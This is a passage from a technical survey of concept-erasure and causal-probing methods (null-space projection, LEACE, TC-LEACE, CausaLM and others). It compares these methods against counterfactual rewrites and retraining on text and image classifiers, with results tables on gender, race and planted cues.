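The theorem covers both kinds of damage. The first projection either mixes task and concept features or, if the probe relies only on task features, damages those and leaves the concept intact. Later projections can't repair this damage. Each round that removes a new direction also shrinks the representation, and enough rounds can reduce it to nothing. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses the shrinking by projecting with nonlinear probes, which doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, but a nonlinear probe can still rely on task features.

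### What happened to the clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues then ran the test on four datasets without imposing the theorem's assumptions. They varied how often the label and the concept agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. They kept the final layer frozen during the projections, so the ablation involved no refitting.

| Dataset | Task | Concept | Clean classifier after projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
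| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Chance at every level of correlation |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words | Chance whenever there was a correlation |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% whenever there was a correlation |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% whenever there was a correlation |

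On the synthetic text, accuracy collapsed sooner when the correlation was stronger. It eventually collapsed even without any correlation, as one would expect from the theorem's result on repeated projection.

Stopping projection when task accuracy starts to fall can still leave developers with a classifier that depends on a concept it previously ignored. Kumar and colleagues could check this on the synthetic text by changing a sentence's length and recording how much the predicted probability moved. When label and concept agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round of projection. By then, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any projection.

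Someone using amnesic probing would also misread these results, taking the drop in accuracy as evidence that the clean classifiers had used the concept. Elazar and colleagues may still be right about BERT, where they compared the damage with that from removing random directions. But this is a weak control for the problem here, because random directions are no more likely to overlap with the task features than with any others, whereas a probe trained on correlated data tends to pick up the task features.

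### Adversarial removal

*Adversarial removal* tries to erase the concept during training. The developers train the classifier together with a probe for the concept, and adjust the encoder so that the classifier does well and the probe does badly. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can fail for a similar reason. Under their assumptions, training can result in an encoder that keeps some of the concept instead of the correct encoder, because the probe is no more accurate with it and the main classifier has a larger margin.

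To measure the failure on real data, they look at the examples that break the correlation. Their *spuriousness score* is

|1 − (the classifier's accuracy on these examples) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on them)|.

On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on either Twitter dataset. On the synthetic text, where the score was already zero after ordinary training, adversarial training raised it. These results use the adversary strength that removed the concept most effectively. When Kumar and colleagues started adversarial training from a clean classifier, that classifier too began to rely on the concept after a few iterations.

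During adversarial training on MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy levelled off above 50%, and it stayed higher when the label and concept were more strongly correlated. Kumar and colleagues point out that even perfect removal would leave the probe above chance, because the task features predict the concept. If the label and concept agree 80% of the time, guessing the concept from the label is right 80% of the time. A method that continues until the probe is at chance therefore has to delete information about the task as well.

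### Least-squares erasure

So would a better way of finding the concept's direction solve the problem? Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, helps to answer this, because it calculates the direction from averages and doesn't train a probe. *LEACE* proves that three properties of a representation are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.
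- The representation has the same average for every value of the concept.
- Every component of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

A representation with these properties *linearly guards* the concept. For a concept A with two values, write c for the covariance of the representation h with A, Σ for the covariance matrix of h, and μ for its mean. If Σ is invertible, the LEACE formula is

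h′ = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The formula subtracts c in proportion to the bracketed ratio, which is a linear estimate of the concept, up to scale. Of all linear edits (with an added constant) that guard the concept, this one changes the representation least in mean squared distance.

A single projection is enough, which avoids the damage from repeated projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between the group means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection, and disturbed other relations between words less. The choice of method can also change the conclusions of amnesic probing about where BERT relies on parts of speech. *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech from a layer of BERT, while 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360. Null-space projection had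 its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

LEACE guarantees nothing about nonlinear predictors. It equalises the averages over the whole dataset, not within each profession, and they match exactly only on the data used to calculate them. In the paper's experiment with BERT and the biographies, the typical gap between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier recognised fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

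The linear model with two features shows that even exact erasure can damage a clean classifier. There z1 tracks profession, za tracks gender, and the correlation between profession and gender is 0.8. The covariance of the two features with gender is c = (0.8, 1). After LEACE, every linear score has to be unaffected by a shift along c, which leaves only multiples of

z1 − 0.8·za = Y − 0.8·A + noise.

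A clean classifier that uses only z1 correctly classifies 84.1% of each group. After the erasure, it correctly classifies 57.4% of female nurses and male professors, and 95.3% of male nurses and female professors. Refitting can't change this, because the erasure leaves only one number per person. Setting za to zero instead would not have affected the clean classifier.

### Independence overall and independence given the label

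This damage comes from the goal of the erasure. LEACE makes the average score the same for women and men. This is a linear form of *marginal independence*, which means that the score carries no information about gender. But 90% of the women in the example are nurses and only 10% of the men are, so women should get higher average scores for "nurse". *Conditional independence* given the label requires only that the score carry no information about gender among people with the same profession. The score z1 meets this condition but is not marginally independent of gender.

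He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the two goals conflict in general. If a score's average depends only on the profession, then

E[s | woman] − E[s | man] = β · (E[s | nurse] − E[s | professor]),

where β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. In the example, β is 0.8 and the average of z1 differs by 2 between the professions, so it differs by 1.6 between the sexes. Linear erasure forces the left side to be zero. If β isn't zero, a linear score must then either have the same average for both professions or treat women and men in the same profession differently. Perfect nonlinear erasure doesn't escape this. He and colleagues show that any score that is fully independent of gender and still informative about profession must depend on gender within a profession.

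Which condition should a classifier meet if it is to ignore the concept? Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the answer depends on the causal graph. They call a predictor *counterfactually invariant* if its prediction for each example would be the same had the concept been different. Nobody can observe all the counterfactual texts, but invariance has consequences in ordinary data:

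- If the label causes the text, the prediction must be independent of the concept given the label.
- If the text causes the label, and the concept and the label have a hidden common cause, the prediction must be independent of the concept overall.
- If the text causes the label, and the correlation comes from how someone selected the examples, the prediction must again be independent given the label. This case also requires that the text help to predict the label only through the parts the concept doesn't affect, once the concept is known.

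Product reviews illustrate the first two cases. A product's category influences what people write about it, so predicting the category falls under the first case. Readers decide whether a review is helpful by reading it, so predicting helpfulness falls under the second. In the biographies, the person's profession shapes the text, so the right condition is independence *given the profession*, even though gender and profession share a cause. Marginal erasure therefore imposes a condition that a good model trained on debiased data doesn't satisfy.

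Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty on differences between the scores for the two values of the concept, applied either overall (marginal) or separately for each label (conditional). In one test, where the label caused the text, they planted a cue in reviews by altering the spelling of "the" and "a". Reversing the cue changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy. When the task was to predict the product category, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

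They also used MultiNLI with negation words as the concept. Annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. Null-space projection had reduced the clean classifier to chance on the same dataset. A mistaken goal would explain both failures, but the experiments also differ in other ways, since the penalty is applied during training and projection edits the model afterwards.

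Neither condition guarantees invariance, because both describe distributions, and predictions for individual examples can change without changing the distribution. Training on debiased data also does not guarantee conditional independence. In the linear model with a mixed feature, it left a small effect of gender.

Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, take the case in which the label causes the input and extend it to graphs with mediators. They divide the association between the true label and the prediction into a direct part, an indirect part through mediators, and a spurious part through confounding paths. They prove that the indirect and spurious parts are zero if, given the label, the prediction is independent of the mediators and the variables on the confounding paths. The direct part is then the same at every value of those variables. In their example, most cats are photographed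 outdoors and most dogs indoors, and a classifier that meets the condition can tell the animals apart only by how they look. The result assumes that developers want only the direct path, so someone who considers a mediator legitimate would have to leave it out of the condition. The DISCO method is a training penalty that pushes a network towards this conditional independence, including when the label is continuous.

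### Erasing within each class

He and colleagues also adapt LEACE to the conditional goal with TC-LEACE, which computes the covariance between representation and concept separately for each label and erases only the directions in which the two covary. In the two-feature model, gender affects only za within a profession, so TC-LEACE leaves z1 intact. In the three-feature model, gender shifts the mixed feature z2 and the concept feature za by the same amount, so TC-LEACE leaves z1 and z2 − za, whereas LEACE would overcorrect. Biased and debiased data give the same predictor on these two remaining features.

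This requires data on every combination of concept and label, which the dataset of female nurses and male professors doesn't have.

He and colleagues tested both methods on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The scores below are the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

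| Classifier | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the linear classifier was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in images with a tube than in images without one. The linear model has the same pattern, in that the damage to predictions is greatest for people who fit the correlation. TC-LEACE avoided most of this loss, and an attacker who knows the diagnosis could recover about as much information about tubes after either method. Some of TC-LEACE's advantage could come from preserving a useful shortcut, but it also did better than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808).

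Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated. The improvement over all pairs wasn't statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They compared erased representations with the originals but didn't train a model on debiased data, so only the linear example establishes that erasure matches training on such data.

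Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that a representation could hide gender across the whole dataset and still reveal it among nurses. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each probe on examples from a single randomly chosen class. The classifier still lost accuracy when they removed race from representations of tweets and retrained the final layer to predict sentiment. Accuracy fell from 76% to 75% when both races were equally common in each sentiment class, and from 84% to 67% with an 80–20 split. Some loss is unavoidable with the 80–20 split because race helps to predict the label, but the balanced data suggest that about 76% is possible without race. The probes may have relied on task features that vary within a class, or the repeated projections may have removed too much.

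### Preserving the task and pairing examples

Another response to the damage is to protect the task directly, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed the eraser SPLINCE to do. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) sets out its two constraints. The representation's covariance with the concept must be zero, as in LEACE, and its covariance with the task label must stay unchanged. Both can hold only if the two covariances point in different directions. SPLINCE keeps the linear signal about the task, but its goal is still marginal independence. He et al. show that it must therefore leave a dependence on the concept within at least one class whenever concept and label are correlated.

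SPLINCE and LEACE also delete the same direction, so retraining the classifier removes nearly all of the difference between them. On the X-rays, the results of linear classifiers retrained after each method differed by at most 0.009. With a frozen final layer, SPLINCE can help if there are other features to use. The two-feature model has no others, so SPLINCE only rescales z1 − 0.8·za.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) connects erasure with counterfactual examples. For each value of a concept, the method learns an invertible map from that group's representations to one shared distribution. For example, applying the map for women to the representation of a woman's biography erases gender. Applying the inverse of the map for men to the result then gives a counterfactual representation of a man's biography. The original and its counterfactual have the same erased representation, so developers can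 use the same maps for ablation or to augment the training data.

In Saillenfest's experiments on the biographies, training on erased representations reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2% and the gender gap in recognition from 0.164 to 0.091. Training on original representations together with their counterfactuals reduced accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.1%, and the gap from 0.171 to 0.105. The training sets differed in size, so the comparison is approximate, but adding counterfactuals achieved a similar gap with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

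The maps match *all* women to *all* men, so the goal is still marginal independence. Saillenfest notes that the method mostly shifts representations along the difference between the group means. In the two-feature model that difference is (1.6, 2), so the shift would move a typical female nurse from (1, 1) to (−0.6, −1). She would then look like a male professor but keep the label "nurse" in the augmented data. Most of the 28 professions in the real biographies are less closely tied to gender than in this model, which may be why augmentation worked as well as it did.

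### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose checking each edit before drawing conclusions from it. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the targeted property, and *selectivity* measures how little it changed another property. Both range from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the edit's *reliability*. To measure completeness and selectivity, Canby and colleagues train separate probes on data in which the two properties are independent, so that the probes can't detect one property by relying on the other.

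They tested BERT on choosing between singular and plural verbs. The targeted property was whether the subject was singular or plural. The other property was the number of a nearby noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The results for two methods in the last layer, each at its most reliable setting, were:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Null-space projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
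| Switching to the opposite value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as null-space projection, but moves the representation to the other side of their boundaries instead of onto them. Canby and colleagues therefore argue that the problems Kumar and colleagues found are most serious for *removing* a concept and don't discredit edits that replace one value with another. However, AlterRep's selectivity was slightly lower, so its advantage lies entirely in completeness. Canby and colleagues suggest that this advantage arises because a sentence's subject is always singular or plural, so the probes that measure completeness were never trained on a representation like the one that removal produces.

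## Text classifiers checked against rewritten sentences

A probe shows what can still be read from a representation after an edit, but not how the classifier would have responded to a different sentence. Researchers can measure that response directly by changing the sentence, for example by replacing "Sara" with "Dan", and recording how far the prediction moves. They then compare this with the change that an internal edit causes. Feder and colleagues created such sentence pairs to test CausaLM, their method for making a language model forget a concept.

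### An encoder trained to forget

Feder and colleagues use the running example of a classifier that predicts the sentiment of political commentary. The adjectives in an article affect the prediction, and the politician it is about may affect it too. The two are confounded because writers choose different adjectives for different politicians. In the causal graph, both concepts have arrows into the text, and a dashed line between them represents a common cause or an effect of one on the other. They call the adjectives the *treated concept*, whose effect they want to measure, and the politician the *control concept*, which the encoder has to keep.

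The method adds two rounds of training to BERT:

1. Train BERT further on texts from the task, with its usual objectives and two extra classifiers attached, one for each concept.
2. Train a classifier for the task itself, such as sentiment, on the resulting encoder.

The loss in the first round is

L = L_BERT + L_control − λ · L_treated,

where L_BERT covers BERT's original objectives, such as predicting hidden words, and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. As in the adversarial removal that Kumar and colleagues tested, the minus sign applies only to the encoder, so the extra classifier for adjectives still learns to detect them. But this round doesn't use the task labels, so the forgetting doesn't compete directly with the task.

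The resulting model most resembles an ablated model after refitting, except that here the ablation is a round of training that changes the whole encoder. Both the ablation and the refitting use the original, confounded data.

### Two texts or two classifiers

Let f_k(x) be the probability that the original classifier gives to class k on the text x, and g_k(x) the probability from the classifier built on the forgetting encoder. If x′ is the rewritten text, the two quantities that Feder and colleagues compare are

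true effect = average of Σ_k |f_k(x′) − f_k(x)|,

estimate = average of Σ_k |g_k(x) − f_k(x)|.

The true effect compares one classifier's predictions on two texts, and the estimate compares two classifiers' predictions on the same text. Both lie between 0 and 2, because probability that moves from one class to another counts twice.

The estimate can differ from the true effect even when g's output no longer depends on gender. Suppose f gives "joy" a probability of 70% for a sentence about Sara and 50% for the same sentence about Dan, with "sadness" as the only other class. The true effect, summed over both classes, is 0.4. If g gives "joy" 60% for both sentences, the estimate is only 0.2. If g gives it 80% for both, perhaps because its final layer now puts more weight on the emotion words, the estimate is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which matches the true effect by coincidence.

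When g treats both versions alike and both count equally, the estimate is at least half the true effect, by the triangle inequality. This is only a lower bound, so the estimate can be large even when the true effect is zero. Feder and colleagues mention a related limitation. Rewriting a sentence switches gender from one value to the other, but their method can only compare a representation that encodes gender with one that doesn't.

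### How close the estimates came

The gender and race tests use 33,738 sentences generated from 42 templates about people's feelings, and the classifier has to name the mood. Each sentence has one counterpart with the other gender's name and pronouns, and another that swaps a name typical of Europeans for one typical of African Americans, or the reverse. Since nothing else in the templates depends on the person's gender or race, these rewrites are complete counterfactual inputs. For adjectives, the counterfactual inputs are real product and film reviews with every adjective deleted.

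Each dataset comes in three versions. In the balanced version of the mood data, names are random. The gentle and aggressive versions link gender or race to mood, with correlations of about 0.07 and 0.24. The corresponding correlations between adjectives and positive sentiment are 0.06, 0.40 and 0.76. The results were:

| Concept | Training data | True effect | CausaLM | Difference in conditional means | Null-space projection |
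| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender | gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race | gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |
| Adjectives | balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
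| Adjectives | gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.04 of the true effect, and they rise when the true effect rises sharply. Their relative errors are much larger for small effects. On balanced data, the estimate is 45% too high for gender and more than three times the true effect for race.

Some of this excess may come from comparing two separately trained classifiers. Their predictions would differ slightly even if nothing had been removed from the encoder, and taking absolute values keeps these differences from cancelling out. Feder and colleagues define a suitable control, a classifier built on a BERT model that had the same further training without the removal, but don't include it in their tables of estimates.

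Null-space projection overestimated every effect. The worst case was race on balanced data, where the classifier barely used race but the estimate implied that removing it would shift about 30% of the probability to other moods. Feder and colleagues suggest that the projection also destroyed information about the control concept, which the method does not protect. The overestimate may also come from comparing two different classifiers. The original reads BERT's output for every word, but the one used with projection is a logistic regression on a single summary vector, so any difference between the two designs is counted as an effect of race.

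Other common measures also failed to capture the true effect. The difference in conditional means underestimated it in seven of the nine cases. For gender, the gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's moods was 0.003 on both the balanced and the aggressive data, although the true effect was more than twice as large on the aggressive data.

### The control concept and the assumed graph

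The control concept is included because removing one concept from an encoder can also remove another that correlates with it. If commentators use harsh adjectives mostly for one politician, training can remove information about the adjectives partly by removing information about who the article is about. The second classifier would then differ from the first for both reasons, and the estimated effect of the adjectives would include the effect of the politician's identity.

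Feder and colleagues checked for this by training new classifiers to detect each concept in the forgetting encoder's output. The classifiers' accuracy on the treated concept was barely above chance for gender and adjectives, and somewhat higher for race and topics. On the control concepts, it was only 2 to 10 percentage points lower than with the original BERT. Researchers can also run these checks on ordinary data, without rewritten sentences, but the checks only cover concepts that someone thought to list.

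Topics are a harder case because their shares in a text add up to one, so less of one means more of another. When Feder and colleagues removed a topic typical of film reviews from BERT's representations, adding a second control topic lowered the estimated effect from 0.207 to 0.190 on balanced data and left it almost unchanged on aggressive data (0.605 and 0.607). Without rewritten reviews, they could not tell which estimate was closer to the truth. They could only confirm that the effect was larger for film reviews than for any other kind, as expected.

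If the graph omits a confounder, the estimate has the error just described. Using a mediator as a control concept causes a different error. Suppose a researcher wants the full effect of the politician on the prediction and uses adjectives as the control. The encoder then keeps the adjectives that were chosen because of the politician, so the estimate leaves out the politician's effect through those adjectives.

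Feder and colleagues discuss a medical version of this problem, in which a patient's depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts lead a doctor to recommend a treatment, and the recommendation determines what the doctor writes. Removing depression from the encoder's representation measures its direct and indirect effects together, because no encoder can keep everything about the recommendation while dropping one of its causes. If depression is the only cause of the recommendation, the method can't estimate the effect of either depression or the recommendation.

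### From aggressive to balanced data

A forgetting encoder can also serve as a remedy for bias. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the aggressive data and tested them on balanced data, where the link between concept and label no longer helps:

| Concept | Original BERT | BERT with further training, no forgetting | Forgetting encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjectives | 75.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
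| Topics | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.2% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Race | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Further training without forgetting slightly reduced accuracy, so the gains come from the extra objectives. The comparison shows that forgetting helps, but it doesn't include a classifier trained on balanced data, so it can't show whether forgetting produces the same model as training on such data would.

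The table of effects suggests that removing a concept from the encoder doesn't match training on debiased data, at least for gender. The true effects on balanced data come from classifiers trained on debiased data. For race, changing the training data reduced the effect from 0.345 to 0.014. For gender, the effect fell only from 0.210 to 0.086, even though gender was no longer correlated with mood. Feder and colleagues conclude that BERT itself carries gender information that affects the predictions. An encoder with all gender information removed would reduce the effect to zero, so its classifier would be less sensitive to gender than the one trained on debiased data.

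### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

A method can estimate an average effect correctly and still be wrong about most individual texts. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore built *CEBaB*, a test that compares effects one text at a time. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them, changing one aspect and leaving the rest unchanged. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter might be rewritten once to call the lobster terrible and once to leave out the food.

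This produced 15,089 texts. Five people labelled every aspect of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The majority label matched the goal of the rewrite 99% of the time. The classifiers being tested predict the star rating, and their main training set contains only one version of each review, so they can't learn the effects by comparing versions.

For each pair, the true effect is the change in the classifier's vector of outputs. An explanation method's error is the distance between this change and the one the method predicts, averaged over pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two vectors, the difference in norms compares only their lengths, and Euclidean distance depends on both.

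The baseline makes no internal edit. To predict how a classifier's score would change if bad food became good, it finds another real review that a separate classifier labels as having good food and otherwise the same aspects, then takes the difference between the two reviews' scores. This was the best method overall for a five-class BERT classifier. Null-space projection matched the best result on direction but not on length, and CausaLM didn't match the best result on any of the three measures.

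Removal methods are at a disadvantage here because they can only predict the effect of making an aspect unmentioned. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while changing it from bad to unmentioned raised it by 1.00. A removal method predicts the same change for both. Abraham and colleagues also suspect that methods do better when they stay close to the original classifier, as null-space projection and the baseline do. CausaLM trains a new classifier, so any other difference between the two classifiers adds to its error.

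In the rewrites, better food raised human ratings by 1.84 stars, close to the 1.90 for the BERT classifier. Better service raised human ratings by 0.98 stars and the classifier's by 1.42, while better ambiance raised them by 0.93 and 1.27. The classifier therefore relied on service and ambiance considerably more than people did, although nobody had planted a bias in the data.

### Setting a value instead of removing it

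One way around the handicap is to replace the concept's value instead of deleting it. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, do this with the directions that null-space projection or LEACE finds. Let P be the projection that removes those directions. To give a text with representation h the value c, they take representations g from other texts with that value and compute

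h′ = Ph + (I − P)g,

then average the predictions over many choices of g. Everything outside the concept's directions comes from the original text, and the rest comes from texts with the desired value. This is resample ablation restricted to one value of the concept.

They mix texts because of the correlation problem that also affects erasure. If "walk" occurred only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, removing all information about number would also remove the choice of verb. Guerner and colleagues judge a direction by its effect when its value is independent of everything else in the representation. Redrawing the concept feature with a new coin flip served the same purpose in the linear model of the biographies.

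On the restaurant reviews, setting the value improved both methods. These are the errors for BERT with five classes, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction | Direction and length | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best result from the other methods | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Null-space projection, removing | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Null-space projection, setting | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| LEACE, removing | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
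| LEACE, setting | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The edits now predict the direction of the change better than any of the original methods, but still not its size. With GPT-2 as the classifier, however, all four edits had direction errors between 0.98 and 1.00, compared with 0.59 for the best other method. An error of 1 means the predicted change is perpendicular to the true one, so these edits predicted almost nothing about the direction.

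The same technique worked much better for the simple concept of grammatical number. Guerner and colleagues could make GPT-2 and Llama 2 choose singular or plural verbs on demand by changing one direction, almost as reliably as the unedited models choose the correct form. The technique failed for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2. Whether an edit matches a rewritten input therefore depends heavily on the concept and the model.

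### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models can now write realistic counterfactual texts, which were too hard to generate when Feder and colleagues published CausaLM in 2021. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses such texts to address a weakness of human rewrites. Someone who edits a finished review to make the food sound worse may leave the rest unchanged, but a diner who was actually served a terrible lobster might also have been less forgiving about the waiter.

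They write the program that generates the data explicitly, as a structural causal model with at least eight concepts. One of their three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants. In its graph, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through mediators such as education and work experience. A statement and its counterfactual come about as follows:

1. Draw the random noise and compute every concept from its causes.
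2. Pick a persona, with details such as motivations and skills, and a template taken from a real statement.
3. Have the language model GPT-4o write the text from the concepts, persona and template, with no randomness in its choice of words.
4. Change one concept, recompute everything it causes with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

A counterfactual applicant of the other gender may therefore also have a different education. In the linear model, full and surface-only rewriting differed in whether they included such further changes.

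The choice matters for which methods look good. Toker and colleagues recount that on the human-written restaurant reviews, asking a language model to write the counterfactual had worked better than finding a similar real review. On their own datasets the order was reversed. They suggest that language models imitate the way people edit short texts, which helps only when the benchmark consists of such edits. For descriptions of symptoms, where the task is to detect a disease, the results were:

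| Method | Error | Effects in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar text, found with an encoder trained on the task | 0.36 | 75% |
| Similar text, found by predicted concepts | 0.48 | 69% |
| Counterfactual written by a language model | 0.67 | 36% |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 46% |

The last column shows how often a method correctly judges which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so LEACE provided no useful ranking. LEACE was tested only on this dataset because removing a symptom clearly means that the patient doesn't have it. The handicap that removal methods had with restaurant reviews therefore can't explain the result.

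Anyone can measure the exact effect on the classifier by running it on both texts in a pair, but it is uncertain whether the texts differ in the right way to serve as ground truth. Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" instead of gold. The counterfactuals are exactly right for the program that generated them, but that program includes GPT-4o, and its causal graph isn't meant to be an accurate picture of the world. If GPT-4o describes women's work in warmer language, this counts as an effect of gender in the benchmark, whether or not real applicants write that way. A good score shows that a method can recover effects in a known system of realistic complexity, but not that the same effects exist in real job applications.

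*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses generated texts as data instead of as a standard. A language model rewrites each text repeatedly, trying to change one concept each time, and labels the concepts in the result. The researchers keep a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. They then use these texts to infer a causal graph of how the model being explained gets from concepts to its prediction. They have no true graph to compare it with, so they test whether the causes it assigns to each variable predict that variable better than other concepts do.

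The same model writes the texts, checks them and supplies the predictions. This suits a study of how that model recognizes concepts, but a side effect that the model fails to detect will pass the check. For a claim about gender or race in the ordinary sense, people would have to label the texts, as the raters did for the restaurant reviews.

Another advantage of generated data is that the effect of each concept on the *label* is known. Toker and colleagues compared this effect with the concept's effect on classifiers trained on the data. In the job applications, the effect of gender was 0.37 in the data and between 0.36 and 0.43 in the three trained classifiers. The effect of age was 0.91 in the data but only 0.50 to 0.61 in the classifiers. Knowing the whole data-generating process is therefore not enough to determine how strongly a trained classifier will depend on a concept.

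### Matching the inputs without matching the retrained model

All of these tests check whether an internal edit predicts how an existing classifier responds to different texts. They don't check whether the edit predicts how a classifier trained on different data would behave. In the linear models of the biographies, an edit can match either result without matching the other.

In the three-feature model, swapping the names and pronouns in any biography has the same effect as patching the concept feature from the swapped version into the original. For the classifier trained on biased data, changing masculine names and pronouns to feminine ones raises the score for "nurse" by 0.27. After training on debiased data, the same swap lowers the score by 0.47, because that classifier uses names and pronouns to correct the mixed feature. The patch therefore perfectly predicts how the original classifier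 responds to rewritten biographies, but gets even the sign wrong for the retrained classifier.

The reverse happens in the two-feature model. Ablating the concept feature and refitting gives exactly the debiased-data model. CausaLM's method estimates the effect of gender from the average difference between the original scores and the new ones. Here, with Gaussian noise and both versions of each biography weighted equally, that estimate is about 0.46, but flipping gender changes the original score by 0.86. The edit would therefore look like a failure when checked against rewritten inputs, even though it matches retraining exactly.

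A match on inputs is still useful to a developer because it shows that the edit captures what the current classifier responds to when the text changes in that way, and how strongly it responds. But retraining also changes the weights on every other feature and may change the encoder, and running pairs of sentences through the old classifier can't reveal those changes. The mood sentences would make it easy to compare the edit with retraining. A researcher could add each rewritten sentence to the aggressive training data with its label unchanged, which is full counterfactual augmentation, then train a classifier on the result and compare it with the forgetting encoder sentence by sentence.

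## Image classifiers with a planted cue: projection against training on counterfactual images

Experimenters can themselves plant the unwanted concept in images. When they paste an object into a photograph, they still have the original, so they can measure exactly how much the object changes a classifier's prediction.

### Cues with a known effect

Goyal and colleagues built three datasets of this kind. The first contains the red and green bars whose colour a network ignored even when colour matched orientation 90% of the time. In the second, the classifier has to tell photographs of bathrooms from photographs of showers, and some of the photographs have an object pasted in at a fixed place. They chose two classes that are easy to confuse because the networks ignored the object when the scenes were more distinct. The third contains handwritten digits, and each digit from 0 to 9 has its own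 typical colour.

They trained classifiers on versions with different amounts of bias and measured the causal concept effect of the cue on each:

| Cue | Share of each class with the cue | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Difference in conditional means | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
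| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The difference in conditional means is too large in every row. TCAV scores are shares of examples, so they needn't equal the true effect, but they also track it poorly. The bars have a TCAV score of 0.96 whether the true effect is 0.39 or 0.47, and a score of 0.76 when the effect is zero.

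Changing the data from 99% and 1% to 60% and 40% and training again removed the true effect of the bars' colour and reduced that of the pasted object by about four fifths. The architecture matters too, since a deep network relied more on the colour of the digits than a small one did.

### Counterfactuals from a generative model

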